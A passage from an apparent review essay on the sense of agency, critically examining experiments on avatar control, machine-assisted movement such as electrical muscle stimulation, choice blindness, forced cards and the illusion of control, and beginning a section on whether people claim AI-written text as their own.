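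Hapuarachchi and Kitazaki instead split control of the avatar between two people, one moving its left arm and the other its right. Ten pairs took part, and both partners saw the avatar's body from a first-person view. They reached for the same target, for separate targets that both could see, or for separate targets when each could see only their own.

People always felt much more control over their own arm than over their partner's. But they felt more control over their partner's arm when they shared its target or could see that target than when they could not see it (p = .018 and .031). This resembles the helping-hands results, except that people could work out the next movement from the target, without instructions.

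The evidence is weak, however. The main analysis treated the 20 participants as independent, although the members of a pair saw and affected the same avatar. When the researchers took the pairs into account, knowing the target no longer had a reliable effect on felt control over the partner's arm. At the end of each task, a virtual knife stabbed one of the avatar's hands. Skin conductance rose more when the knife hit the hand the person controlled, but knowing the partner's target made no difference.

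When an arm reaches for a target that only its owner can see, it seems to anyone else to go nowhere in particular, and people may give it low ratings because it looks strange. When people share a target, the two arms also move to the same place, perhaps at about the same time, so a person's own arm may have given them some of the sensations they would expect from controlling both.

### Binding with virtual hands

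Several researchers have used temporal binding to look for a sense of agency in virtual reality without asking participants about it. Binding is a doubtful measure of agency, but these experiments at least show which changes to an avatar affect binding.

In *Neural correlates of an illusionary sense of agency caused by virtual reality*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the sense of agency while people lay still in a brain scanner and watched an avatar's hand press a button, followed 250 milliseconds later by a tone. Between two rounds of this task, participants spent half an hour playing games in virtual reality, such as popping bubbles. One group of 24 saw the avatar's hand copy their own, while the other 21 participants played the same games with an invisible hand.

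Binding rose from 49 to 95 milliseconds in the group that had seen and controlled the hand, but did not rise reliably in the other group. Cai and colleagues conclude that controlling an avatar can produce an illusion of agency when people later only watch it. They also found that activity in part of the right parietal cortex changed differently in the two groups.

The behavioural result is less impressive because the two groups ended up almost level. The published averages imply that the other group's binding rose from 73 to 89 milliseconds. Binding increased more in the group that controlled the hand largely because that group started lower, which could be chance. The difference in increase only just reached significance (p = .045), and nearly half of the controlling group's increase came from a change in how people timed tones when the avatar's hand had not moved. The groups did not differ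 in their answers to questions about agency and ownership.

*My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reports two experiments with 70 adults, 35 in each. Participants pressed a button to light a virtual bulb, or an experimenter pressed their finger down on it. The avatar's hands never moved in one experiment and copied the participant's in the other. People gave higher ratings of agency when they had pressed the button themselves, whether or not the avatar moved. But binding was stronger for their own presses only when the avatar copied them and the bulb lit up after 200 milliseconds. With a delay of 600 milliseconds, binding was weaker for their own presses in both experiments.

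The copying itself may not explain this difference. Participants had to look at the bulb and could not see their hands while doing so. Those with the copying avatar had also practised in front of a virtual mirror, and they answered by touching a panel with virtual fingers, whereas the others used a keypad.

Zopf and colleagues had 30 people press a button while watching either a virtual hand or a small sphere move in the same direction as their finger or in the opposite direction. On average, participants judged the delay between the press and a tone to be 199 milliseconds when the directions matched and 219 milliseconds when they did not. These estimates did not depend on whether participants saw a hand or a sphere, although they felt more ownership of the hand. Their answers to a questionnaire about agency did not depend on the direction of movement.

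*Human bodies in virtual worlds* (Girondini, Mariano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 papers that used indirect measures of agency or ownership in virtual reality. Changing how the avatar's movements matched the user's, or who controlled them, strongly affected the indirect measures of agency, but changing the avatar's appearance or position had no effect. The indirect measures and people's ratings agreed in some cases but not in others.

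### What makes an avatar's movement acceptable

People are most likely to accept a movement they did not make when they see it from the position of their own eyes. *Characterizing first and third person viewpoints and their alternation for embodied interaction* reports that agency ratings fell when the avatar's movements did not match the user's, but stayed positive in the first-person view. The paper suggests that people felt they partly controlled the body because they could steer their view by turning their heads. If so, the feeling had some basis, since they did control the view.

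Even with a first-person view, a virtual body's movements feel less like one's own when they contradict the movements one is making. The speaking illusion was weaker when people moved and the avatar did something else, but it was strong when both they and the avatar's limbs stayed still. This is consistent with the comparator model, because only someone who moves has a prediction that the avatar can violate. A long delay or the feel of an outside force on one's finger is also evidence against being in control. Without such evidence, people seem to rely more on what they expect, and they readily accept a movement that reaches their target or that their body often makes.

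Sitting still also prevents people from finding out that they don't control the avatar's limbs. In Banakou and Slater's second study, the experimenters told participants not to move. Participants tended to agree that if they had moved their arms, hands or legs, the avatar would have moved too. It would not have, because the system was tracking only their heads.

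## Does control feel like one's own when a machine helps with the movement?

The avatars changed what people saw of their movements. A machine can also supply part of the movement, by pulling a cursor towards its target, choosing an aircraft's new heading or sending a current through a muscle. The user still contributes, so the question is how much of the result they credit to themselves and whether they notice the help.

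### A cursor with help

In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues had 24 people move a cursor to one of two targets and click on it. A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later. In three of four blocks of trials, software pulled the cursor towards the nearest target. At the highest strength, the cursor carried on to the target even if the participant stopped moving the mouse.

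The researchers measured the sense of agency only through temporal binding, taking shorter estimates of the delay before the beep as a sign of more agency. They did not ask participants to rate their control.

| Help from the software | Average error in estimating the delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 |
| Mild | −16.3 |
| Medium | +9.9 |
| High | +4.5 |

Coyle and colleagues conclude that there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help without reducing the sense of agency, but their data would also fit a gradual decline. The drop from mild to medium help is only 26 milliseconds, and the comparison of all four levels barely reached significance (p = .05). They found that mild help made no difference, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 26 milliseconds either way, so mild help could have had an effect as large as the drop from mild to medium.

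After each block, an experimenter asked participants whether they had noticed any problems, and their comments suggested that they noticed even the mild help.

The other experiment in the paper is a reason to be cautious about the measure. Eighteen people produced a beep by pressing a button or by tapping their own forearm. Binding was 43 milliseconds with the button and 109 with the arm, which Coyle and colleagues interpret as a greater sense of agency. But participants had the same control over the beep in both cases, and binding may have increased only because the arm tap gave them an extra sensation of touch.

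### Sharing the controls of an aircraft

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, collected ratings from thirteen people with no particular flying expertise who supervised a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared on its path, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to put it into effect. The researchers automated these steps one at a time.

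| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Set the heading | Put it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Software | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Software | Software | Participant |
| Full | Software | Software | Software |

After nine trials at each level, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with every step the software took over, F(3,36) = 46.2. At the first three levels, the participants' last action was the same button press, so their ratings evidently also depended on whether they had chosen and set the heading themselves.

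These ratings are mostly accurate. Participants could see what the software was doing, and someone who only confirms a heading has contributed less than someone who chose it. But each person rated all four levels, so they may have ranked the conditions by how much they had done. The results do not show that people would judge their share of the work as accurately if the automation were hidden.

Participants also estimated the delay between the button press and a message about whether the manoeuvre had worked. Their estimates grew longer with more automation, though not reliably at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. In the fully automated condition, they pressed nothing and estimated the delay from a light and a sound to the message, so any difference from the other levels could reflect the absence of movement as well as automation.

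For the average participant, estimates and ratings had a correlation of −.84 across the four levels of automation, which Berberian and colleagues take as support for binding as a measure of agency. This support is weaker than it looks, because any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four points, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Effort, for instance, would also have correlated with the ratings.

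### A finger that taps early

Electrical muscle stimulation can make a person's finger move whether or not they want it to. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, used it to speed up people's reactions. Twelve participants tapped a touchscreen as fast as they could when a target appeared, 50 times each. At a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it, a pulse contracted the muscle that bends the ring finger. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

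When the pulse came just as the target appeared, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to the time people would have tapped anyway, the average was 6.81, but they gained no speed. With pulses between these times, people could tap sooner than usual and still feel that they had done it. Taps up to 80 milliseconds early had an average rating of 5.13, and taps about 160 milliseconds early had an average of 1.89.

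Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to these ratings. If 0 stands for "I did not do it" and 1 for "I did it", it is:

agency = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.017 × (gain − 77.6)))

The gain is the number of milliseconds saved. The curve is at 0.79 with no gain and falls to 0.65 at 40 milliseconds, 0.49 at 80 and 0.20 at 160.

The paper recommends a gain of 80 milliseconds and describes the technique as working "without compromising agency". But the curve crosses the halfway point at roughly 80 milliseconds, so people have already lost much of their sense of agency. In a second experiment, 12 new people rated taps with this timing higher than taps produced by a pulse that came with the target, but lower than taps they made themselves while feeling a harmless tingle.

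Some participants could not tell that the electrical stimulation had moved them. One said that on the trials they rated 7, they had not noticed the stimulation moving their finger, although the stimulation had acted first in many of those trials. Another felt that the stimulation and their own movement had become "integrated". Two did not realise that the timing of the stimulation varied.

It is hard to say whether a rating of 7 is a false claim. The participant meant to tap and would have tapped a moment later without the machine. But the current produced that particular tap and would have done so even if the participant had just decided against tapping, so they had little control over whether it happened.

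### How much time can the machine save?

The figure of 80 milliseconds has not held up well. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, cite an experiment by Veillette and colleagues in which people already disowned half of their taps at a gain of about 40 milliseconds. In their own study, 12 people reacted to a flash and a beep in three conditions. In the first, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, too weak to move the hand, was meant to speed up the reaction. In the second, the researchers aimed a sham pulse at a different part of the brain. In the third, they stimulated the finger muscle, timed to save about as much time as the magnetic pulse.

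Participants felt clearly less agency with muscle stimulation than in the other two conditions, but reaction times did not differ reliably among the three (p = .097). Muscle stimulation can therefore reduce people's sense of agency while saving hardly any time. The weak magnetic pulse did not reliably reduce agency, but it may have had little other effect, since a further analysis suggested that it saved about 8 milliseconds.

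Tanaka and colleagues point out that ratings depend on what else people experience in the same session. Kasahara's participants could compare well-timed stimulation with much cruder stimulation, while Tanaka's could compare it with conditions in which nothing forced their finger to move. This explanation is sensible, and it means that no single number of milliseconds can mark the point where people lose their sense of agency.

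Nagai and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, used both binding and ratings to look for the best time to deliver the stimulation. Seventeen people released a button and pressed it again as quickly as possible, and the stimulation came 0 to 100 milliseconds after the release. The researchers chose 20 milliseconds, the only delay at which people reliably judged the press to be later, and so closer to the tone that followed.

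The ratings did not distinguish that delay from the others. They were lower with real than with sham stimulation at every delay, and the median at 20 milliseconds was 4 out of 7. The binding result is also doubtful. The shift in the perceived time of the press was 23 milliseconds at the chosen delay, the same as with sham stimulation, and 31 milliseconds at a delay of 60. These other shifts missed significance only because they varied more from person to person. In a later test with ten people, ratings with the chosen timing were not reliably lower than with sham stimulation, but with so few people a real drop could easily go undetected.

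### When the user changes their mind

In most of these tasks, the machine produced the movement the user intended. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, tested what happens when the two can conflict by asking 12 people to tap at a green light and keep still at a red one. One kind of stimulation came at a set time after either light, as in Kasahara's technique. The other came only when a sensor detected electrical activity in the user's finger muscle, which starts shortly before the finger moves. This second kind can still save time because a current makes the muscle build up force faster than a voluntary command does. In a simpler test without red lights, it cut the average reaction time from 199 to 175 milliseconds.

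Participants rated how much they felt in control, from 1 to 7.

| Stimulation | Green light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| At a set time | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Triggered by the user's muscle | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The top row shows most clearly how felt control can differ from actual control. Stimulation at a set time worked the same way whatever participants had decided, and they rarely managed to resist it at a red light. They had about as little power to prevent the tap at a green light, but felt more in control because they had meant to tap. Six of the 12 participants said they were sometimes confused about whether they or the machine had started the movement.

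The ratings in the bottom row are harder to interpret. At a red light the muscle-triggered system usually did nothing, so 6.1 is mainly a rating for keeping still. Participants also didn't rate the same task without stimulation, so it is unclear how much agency they lost at a green light. The red lights may also have lowered the ratings for set-time stimulation at green lights, because some people stopped trying after learning that the machine would fire regardless. One said they "would just go loose".

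### Reading intentions from the brain

A brain-computer interface could in principle detect an intention before the muscle becomes active. In *Sense of Agency in Closed-Loop Muscle Stimulation*, Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024) recorded brain activity through the scalp and looked for the build-up that Libet had found before voluntary movements. When the system detected this build-up, it moved the participant's finger with an electric current. Participants felt more agency than when the stimulation came without any intention to move, but less than when they moved unaided.

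The system often misread people's intentions. It scored 0.7 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of intentions it detected. The machine sometimes moved a person's finger when they had not decided to move it, so some loss of the sense of agency was appropriate. If Schurger is right that the build-up of brain activity begins before the brain is committed to moving, even a perfect detector of that build-up could act too soon.

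In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans and colleagues (2015) had people control a display through brain activity and sometimes altered what they saw. People generally felt less agency when the display didn't match their decoded brain activity. But when the alteration corrected an action they were controlling badly, their sense of agency could be high, and could even rise as the mismatch grew.

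In that case people felt more in control because the machine was not using their signals. The helpful finger swaps in virtual reality had a similar effect, but people could feel which finger they had moved. Someone who controls a display by brain activity alone has no moving limb to compare with it, so a successful result is most of their evidence that they are in control.

In *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces*, Serino and colleagues (2022) varied how well feedback matched the commands decoded from a paralysed person's brain implant. They found that activity in the motor cortex reflected both the mismatch and the person's sense of agency. The study extends the question to people who may rely on such devices every day, but it had only one participant, so it cannot show how others would respond.

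### Computer and robot partners

A machine can also act as a separate partner. In Woolford and Suzuki's *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency* (2026), participants pressed a button alone, with a computer or with another person, using devices that physically linked the partners' movements. The type of partner had no overall effect on binding. Within human pairs, people who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed stronger binding, and this pattern was associated with one partner leading and the other following. The relationship did not appear when the partner was a simple computer program.

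Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the movements are. That would explain why a human partner made no difference overall, but it also means equal binding does not show that people felt equally in control with both kinds of partner.

Studies with robots rely even more heavily on binding. In Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues' *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (2022), people judged the time of their own key presses and, in separate blocks, those of a humanoid robot called iCub. They judged both their own presses and the robot's to be later in blocks where a tone followed the press than in blocks without one. The researchers took this as evidence of vicarious agency over the robot.

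The published figures imply a shift of about 19 milliseconds for people's own presses and 11 for the robot's. Roselli and colleagues call the two comparable because the difference just missed significance (p = .05), but with 31 people that is not good evidence that the shifts were equal. Participants also had to press the key themselves when the robot didn't, which happened on a tenth of trials, so they may have been preparing to press it while watching the robot.

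The shift for the robot's presses was larger in people who were more inclined to attribute intentions to robots. Roselli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people chose a key freely or followed instructions from a robot or a person. Binding when following the robot's instructions was stronger in people who considered the robot more human-like. Other researchers have found binding for a human-like artificial hand but not for a robot without human features. These results suggest that a machine's appearance matters. Roselli and colleagues could not test this directly in their own experiment because iCub was the only robot they used.

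Nobody asked the participants whether they felt they had controlled iCub's hand. Binding also changes with factors that have little to do with control. In *The impact of facial expression and communicative gaze of a humanoid robot* (Lombardi, Roselli and colleagues, 2023), people turned their heads towards iCub and then estimated how long it took to respond. The direction of the robot's gaze affected their estimates, but its happy or sad expression did not.

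### When help feels like one's own action

The flight simulator experiment shows that people do not take full credit for a movement just because it achieves what they want. The software steered around the other aircraft, as participants wanted, but they could see it setting the heading, so they rated their own part lower. A well-timed muscle pulse left far less evidence of outside help, because the participant was already about to tap and the tap came only a little early. This fits cue integration, since a small timing error should carry little weight compared with a clear intention and a lifetime of moving one's own fingers. When the pulse came much too early or moved a finger at a red light, the evidence of outside help was much stronger and felt control fell sharply.

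People can notice help and still feel largely in control. Seven participants in the *Myo Action* study described something like collaboration when they used the device to catch a falling pen or play a video game. One put the device's share at 40% and their own at 60%. It seemed to matter that the device acted after they had started to move and usually did not intervene otherwise.

People can have more actual control with visible automation than with help they do not notice. At the third level of the flight simulator, participants could refuse the software's heading by not pressing the button. A person whose finger the machine moved at a set time could not prevent the tap, yet sometimes felt entirely responsible for it.

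This complicates attempts to design machines that preserve the sense of agency. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues suggest that telling operators what a system is about to do could help restore their sense of control. Taped instructions in the helping-hands experiments similarly increased participants' sense of control over arms they could not move at all. An announcement would increase operators' actual control only if they had the time and means to stop the system.

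## Do people claim choices they did not make?

In most of the experiments described so far, people knew what they had meant to do and were wrong only about who or what had done it. People can also be wrong about what they decided. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues handed people photographs they had just rejected and asked why they had chosen them.

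### Explaining the wrong face

The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both cards face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter had hidden a duplicate of the other face behind each photograph. The experimenter slid over the card hidden behind the chosen photograph while a sleeve covered the original, so about two seconds after choosing one face, the participant was looking at the other.

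Participants noticed 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let people who now said they had suspected something pick out the faces they thought had changed. Even counting these later claims, people detected no more than 26% of the switches. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose, but no better when the two faces looked less alike. Inattention to the photographs doesn't explain the misses, because in a computer version with an eye tracker, 18 people looked at the faces both when choosing and when explaining their choices, and still missed nearly two-thirds of the switches.

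Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. People explained choices they had not made with about as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some reasons could only have come from the new face, as when a person who had picked a blonde says she liked the woman's dark hair. Others fitted only the original face, as when a person holding a picture of a solemn woman says he chose her for her smile.

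Many of the reasons participants gave, however, would have fitted either woman, so they are weak evidence that anyone was inventing a past decision. Someone who has to explain why they like the photograph they are holding may simply describe what they see. The experimenter also never asked participants whether the photograph was the one they had chosen.

Among those who noticed none of the switches, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

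People make the same mistake with other kinds of choice. In a supermarket, Hall (2010) and co-workers secretly swapped the jam or tea that shoppers had preferred, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes a field study in which pedestrians identified someone from a line-up and then had to justify choosing a different person. About 68% did not object at the time, and 40% still reported nothing afterwards.

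### Arguing for the other side

A preference between two strangers' faces may be too slight to remember, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered the opposite statements, so someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it.

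Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two. Independent raters who read transcripts of what participants then said judged that 53% had argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but they missed about a third of the reversals even when they had marked an end of the scale.

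*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run during a Swedish election campaign. While a participant filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, the experimenter filled in another that favoured the opposite side, then stuck it over the original. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that placed them in the opposing coalition.

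The researchers report that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and another 6% who were undecided at first. Only 10% switched from one side to the other, while 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided. That is still a large effect for a few minutes' conversation, since voting intentions hardly moved in a control group whose answers nobody had altered.

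The change in voting intention seen in Sweden did not replicate in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the study with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before a presidential election. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers, yet nobody who supported a candidate changed their vote. At the Swedish rate of one in ten, about five would have switched. Online, people missed 55% of 4,848 alterations. Of these participants, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can evidently accept several altered opinions without accepting the political identity that goes with them.

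### Does the change last?

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants rated political statements on a tablet, and the software moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. They then went over these and two unaltered answers with an experimenter. They could correct any answer by pressing a button, and corrected about half of the altered ones. The researchers measured attitudes again a few minutes later and about a week later, before telling participants about the alterations.

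The table gives the share of answers that later fell on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer.

| Type of answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
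| Never altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row overstates the effect of the trick. People tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of, and some of those answers would probably have crossed the middle of the scale anyway. A fairer test counts every altered answer, accepted or not, because the software chose at random which ones to alter. By that test, attitudes moved by about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

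Half of the participants had to give reasons for their answers, while the rest only confirmed them. When people accepted an alteration, those who gave reasons shifted about 10 points further towards the false answer. They may have talked themselves into the new view, but they also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have been different to begin with. Across all altered answers, giving reasons made no reliable difference to the shift in either experiment. People who argued longer for an alteration they had accepted did not shift further. People who took longer on an alteration they corrected did shift somewhat further towards the false answer, although their times included making the correction.

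Changes in people's preferences for faces seem less lasting. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people liked a face more after being told they had chosen it, but according to Strandberg and colleagues, the effect was gone a week later.

### Do people notice and keep quiet?

Participants who notice the wrong face may not want to accuse a scientist of a mistake. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. Pupils widened when the face had been switched, whether or not participants reported the switch, and participants also failed to report mismatches they had detected. The researchers conclude that participants notice the switch but hesitate to say so.

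The reports support that conclusion better than the pupil measurements do. A wider pupil shows that the brain registered something unusual, but the person may not have been aware of it. Similarly, Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants steered against a veering line without knowing which way their hands had moved. In Argentina, too, people were less confident about altered answers they did not correct than about comparable unaltered ones (74 versus 80 out of 100). Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but it could also be conscious doubt too weak to make people change the answer.

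Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, varied how far people trusted the experimenter. Their 77 students chose between faces on a computer and justified each choice by clicking a button. One button was marked "I chose the other card". Between the first and second switches, some students saw a fake error message, and an actor came in to fix the problem and appeared either competent or incompetent.

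At the next switch, 44% of the students who had met the hopeless man pressed the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last switch, the groups no longer differed reliably. The experiment can't show whether the students felt freer to report a mistake or started looking for one. But the button had always let them easily report a switch without confronting anyone, and few had used it before the error, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

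Hall and colleagues make a similar point about the moral survey. Participants seemed surprised when they learned of the trick, and it is hard to see why so many would fake that. Some people probably notice the switch and keep quiet, so published rates of blindness are likely too high, but nobody knows by how much. Marchant and colleagues also cite an experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer first helped people recall how they had made their choice. This suggests that many people could detect a switch but don't ordinarily check.

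### A forced card

Magicians have long exploited this lack of checking. In a *force*, the performer determines which card a spectator ends up with while the spectator believes the choice was free. Some forces influence the choice, for instance by showing one card for slightly longer than the others. Others let the spectator choose freely but lead to the same outcome whatever the choice.

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, tested the Criss-Cross force. The card the magician wants the spectator to take starts on top of the deck. The spectator lifts off as many cards as they like and puts them on the table. The magician lays the rest of the deck crosswise on top, as if to mark the cut, then lifts it off and tells the spectator to take the card underneath. This is always the original top card, wherever the spectator cuts.

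Only two of the 30 people who got a forced card realised it. They felt about as much control over the card as 30 others who got the card they had cut to, with an average of 47 out of 100 across both groups. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The trick worked equally well without distracting the spectator, though magicians had thought it depended on distraction. In a later version, visible numbers on the backs of the cards showed that the "chosen" card had been on top from the start, but 25 of 30 people still missed it.

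These people were wrong about how much control they had, because a different cut would have produced the same card. But they probably did not have an illusory *feeling* of agency, because they knew what their hands had done. When they described the procedure afterwards, most got it wrong, typically thinking that they had taken the card they cut to. Their ratings were reasonable given that belief. Those who saw through the numbered version reported less control.

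### A machine that seemed to choose

People can also disown a choice they did make. In *Simulated thought insertion*, Olson, Landry and colleagues (2016) told 60 people that a sham brain scanner could read and influence thoughts. They named their method after a symptom of psychosis in which people experience thoughts as having been put into their minds. Participants lay in the scanner and thought of arbitrary numbers, and a magic trick made the machine appear to have the same number. The machine supposedly read the number in one task and put it into their heads in the other.

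Participants took longer to decide and felt less control over their choices when they thought the machine was influencing them. Some said an unknown source was directing them towards particular numbers. Nothing had interfered with their thinking in either task, so the difference must have come from what they believed. The result closely resembles those of the facilitated communication experiments, in which students credited a partner with their own answers.

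The experimenters had told participants what the machine would do, so some may have reported less control because that was the expected answer. Their slower decisions make this less likely to be the full explanation, although they might have been slow because they were waiting to feel something. An arbitrary number is also unusually easy to disown, since people rarely know why they thought of 37 rather than 52.

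### Claiming credit for luck

People who choose a lottery ticket know what they chose but may be wrong about whether the choice matters. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their tickets and others took what they were given. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

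People may ask more for a lottery ticket they picked simply because they would regret selling a winner, so the asking price is a questionable measure of how much control they feel. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people think they are more likely to win. Choosing rarely had this effect. When it did, it was because some people already believed certain options were luckier, and choosing let them act on that belief.

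Alloy and Abramson (1979) measured judgements of control directly. On each trial, students either pressed a button or did not, and a green light either came on or did not. Afterwards, the students judged how much control they had had. The correct answer is:

control = probability of the light after pressing − probability of the light after not pressing

If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a person presses the button, the person has no control over it. Students who were not depressed still tended to claim some control when the light came on often or won them money. Depressed students were more accurate, and the idea that depressed people see their control more realistically became famous. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested this idea again with 380 people and found no relation between depression and illusory control.

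The overestimates have a more ordinary explanation. Someone who wants the light to come on will press often. If she presses on 80 of 100 trials, the light will follow 60 presses, and she will have only 20 trials in which to see what happens when she does nothing. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) add that when actual control is zero, any error must be an overestimate. They found that people with a great deal of control tended to *underestimate* it. So people often judge their control poorly, but they do not always overestimate it.

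### Why a decision is easier to get wrong

When a person moves a hand, the muscles, skin and eyes provide continuous feedback that the brain can compare with a prediction. But ticking "agree" on a survey feels much the same as ticking "disagree", and a few minutes later the only evidence of the decision is the mark on the paper and the person's memory. If the two conflict, the person has to decide which to trust.

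Poor memory does not fully explain why people accept altered versions of their choices. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces for likeability and altered three of each person's ratings by three points out of ten. Participants detected about 41% of the changes (the paper's summary wrongly gives this as the share they missed). The researchers then told them that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals. Participants gave the exact original rating for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had detected, which was not a reliable difference, and they hardly ever repeated the false rating. They may have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering, but either way they could have detected many of the changes they missed.

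People's memories can change after they accept a false answer as their own. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping, answered questions about it, and then discussed their answers, some of which the experimenter had secretly altered. Most of those who missed an alteration later remembered the film as the altered answer described it.

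Plausibility seems to matter more. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that people corrected only 12% of alterations to a paper survey but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure. It suggests that people reason, probably without realising it, that since they wrote the answers, either the answers are right or they made several large errors. Suppose a person remembers agreeing with a statement but sees a mark next to "disagree". If, to use invented numbers, people misremember one answer in 20, tick the wrong end one time in 50, and have their survey secretly replaced one time in a million, there is about a 71% chance that she has misremembered (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.02)). She will probably accept the mark, and if she doesn't, she will blame her own carelessness.

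People who notice something wrong still claim choices they did not make. In the Swedish election study, everyone who corrected an answer said that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one participant suspected a trick. In the Buenos Aires study, nobody suspected one. These people rejected the opinion but still believed they had made a mark that the experimenter had made. This is the clearest false claim in the research on choice blindness, although the researchers counted these corrections as successful detections.

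It is also the best evidence that errors about decisions resemble errors about movements. When van den Bos and Jeannerod's participants could not tell two hands apart, they tended to say "mine", presumably because a hand in that position had nearly always been theirs. Likewise, the marks on a person's own survey have nearly always been made by that person. Believing that there could be another cause has the opposite effect in both kinds of research. The incompetent experimenter made people readier to reject a choice they had not made, and the sham scanner made them feel less in control of their own choices.

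The result with the photographs is a weaker parallel, because participants had chosen a face and were wrong only about which one. Their mistake may be closer to overlooking a change in a scene than to claiming another person's action. The forced card result mainly shows that people misunderstand or misremember an unfamiliar procedure, and the lottery ticket result shows little about agency.

Self-image has no obvious counterpart in the simplest movement experiments. It can lead people to stand by a false answer, because those who think of themselves as consistent and careful have a reason to defend what they apparently wrote. It can also help them resist being swayed. About half of the Swedish participants whose vote did not change said they had ignored the total because of their ideology or how they had voted before.

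A false claim about an opinion can also become true, unlike a false claim to have made another person's arm movement. Someone who accepts an altered answer about school policy may still hold that view a week later, and by then it is her opinion, even if someone else marked the answer.

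## Do people take AI-written text and ideas for their own?

Unlike people in the choice blindness experiments, who did not know that someone had altered their answers, someone who asks an AI to write a letter knows at the time that the AI wrote it. If they later call the letter their own, they may be following a custom about whose name goes on a letter, without being mistaken about who wrote it, or they may have forgotten.

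Researchers who study writing with AI measure at least four different things, and they often call more than one of them "ownership" or "authorship."

| What they measure | Typical question | Can the answer be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | Who was in control of the content? | Yes, if the writer's choices made more or less difference than the writer thinks |
| Psychological ownership | Does this text feel like yours? | Hardly, because it describes a feeling |
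| Declared authorship | Whose name goes on it? | Only by some rule or custom about credit |
| Source memory | Did you or the AI come up with this? | Yes, and a log of the session can show it |

People can feel in control of how a text is written without feeling that it is theirs, and can put their name to it without later remembering which ideas were their own. A manager might send an AI's draft back five times until it suits her and feel fully in control, yet feel no attachment to the result. She might sign it anyway, and a month later be unsure which of the arguments were hers.

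### Signing what an AI wrote

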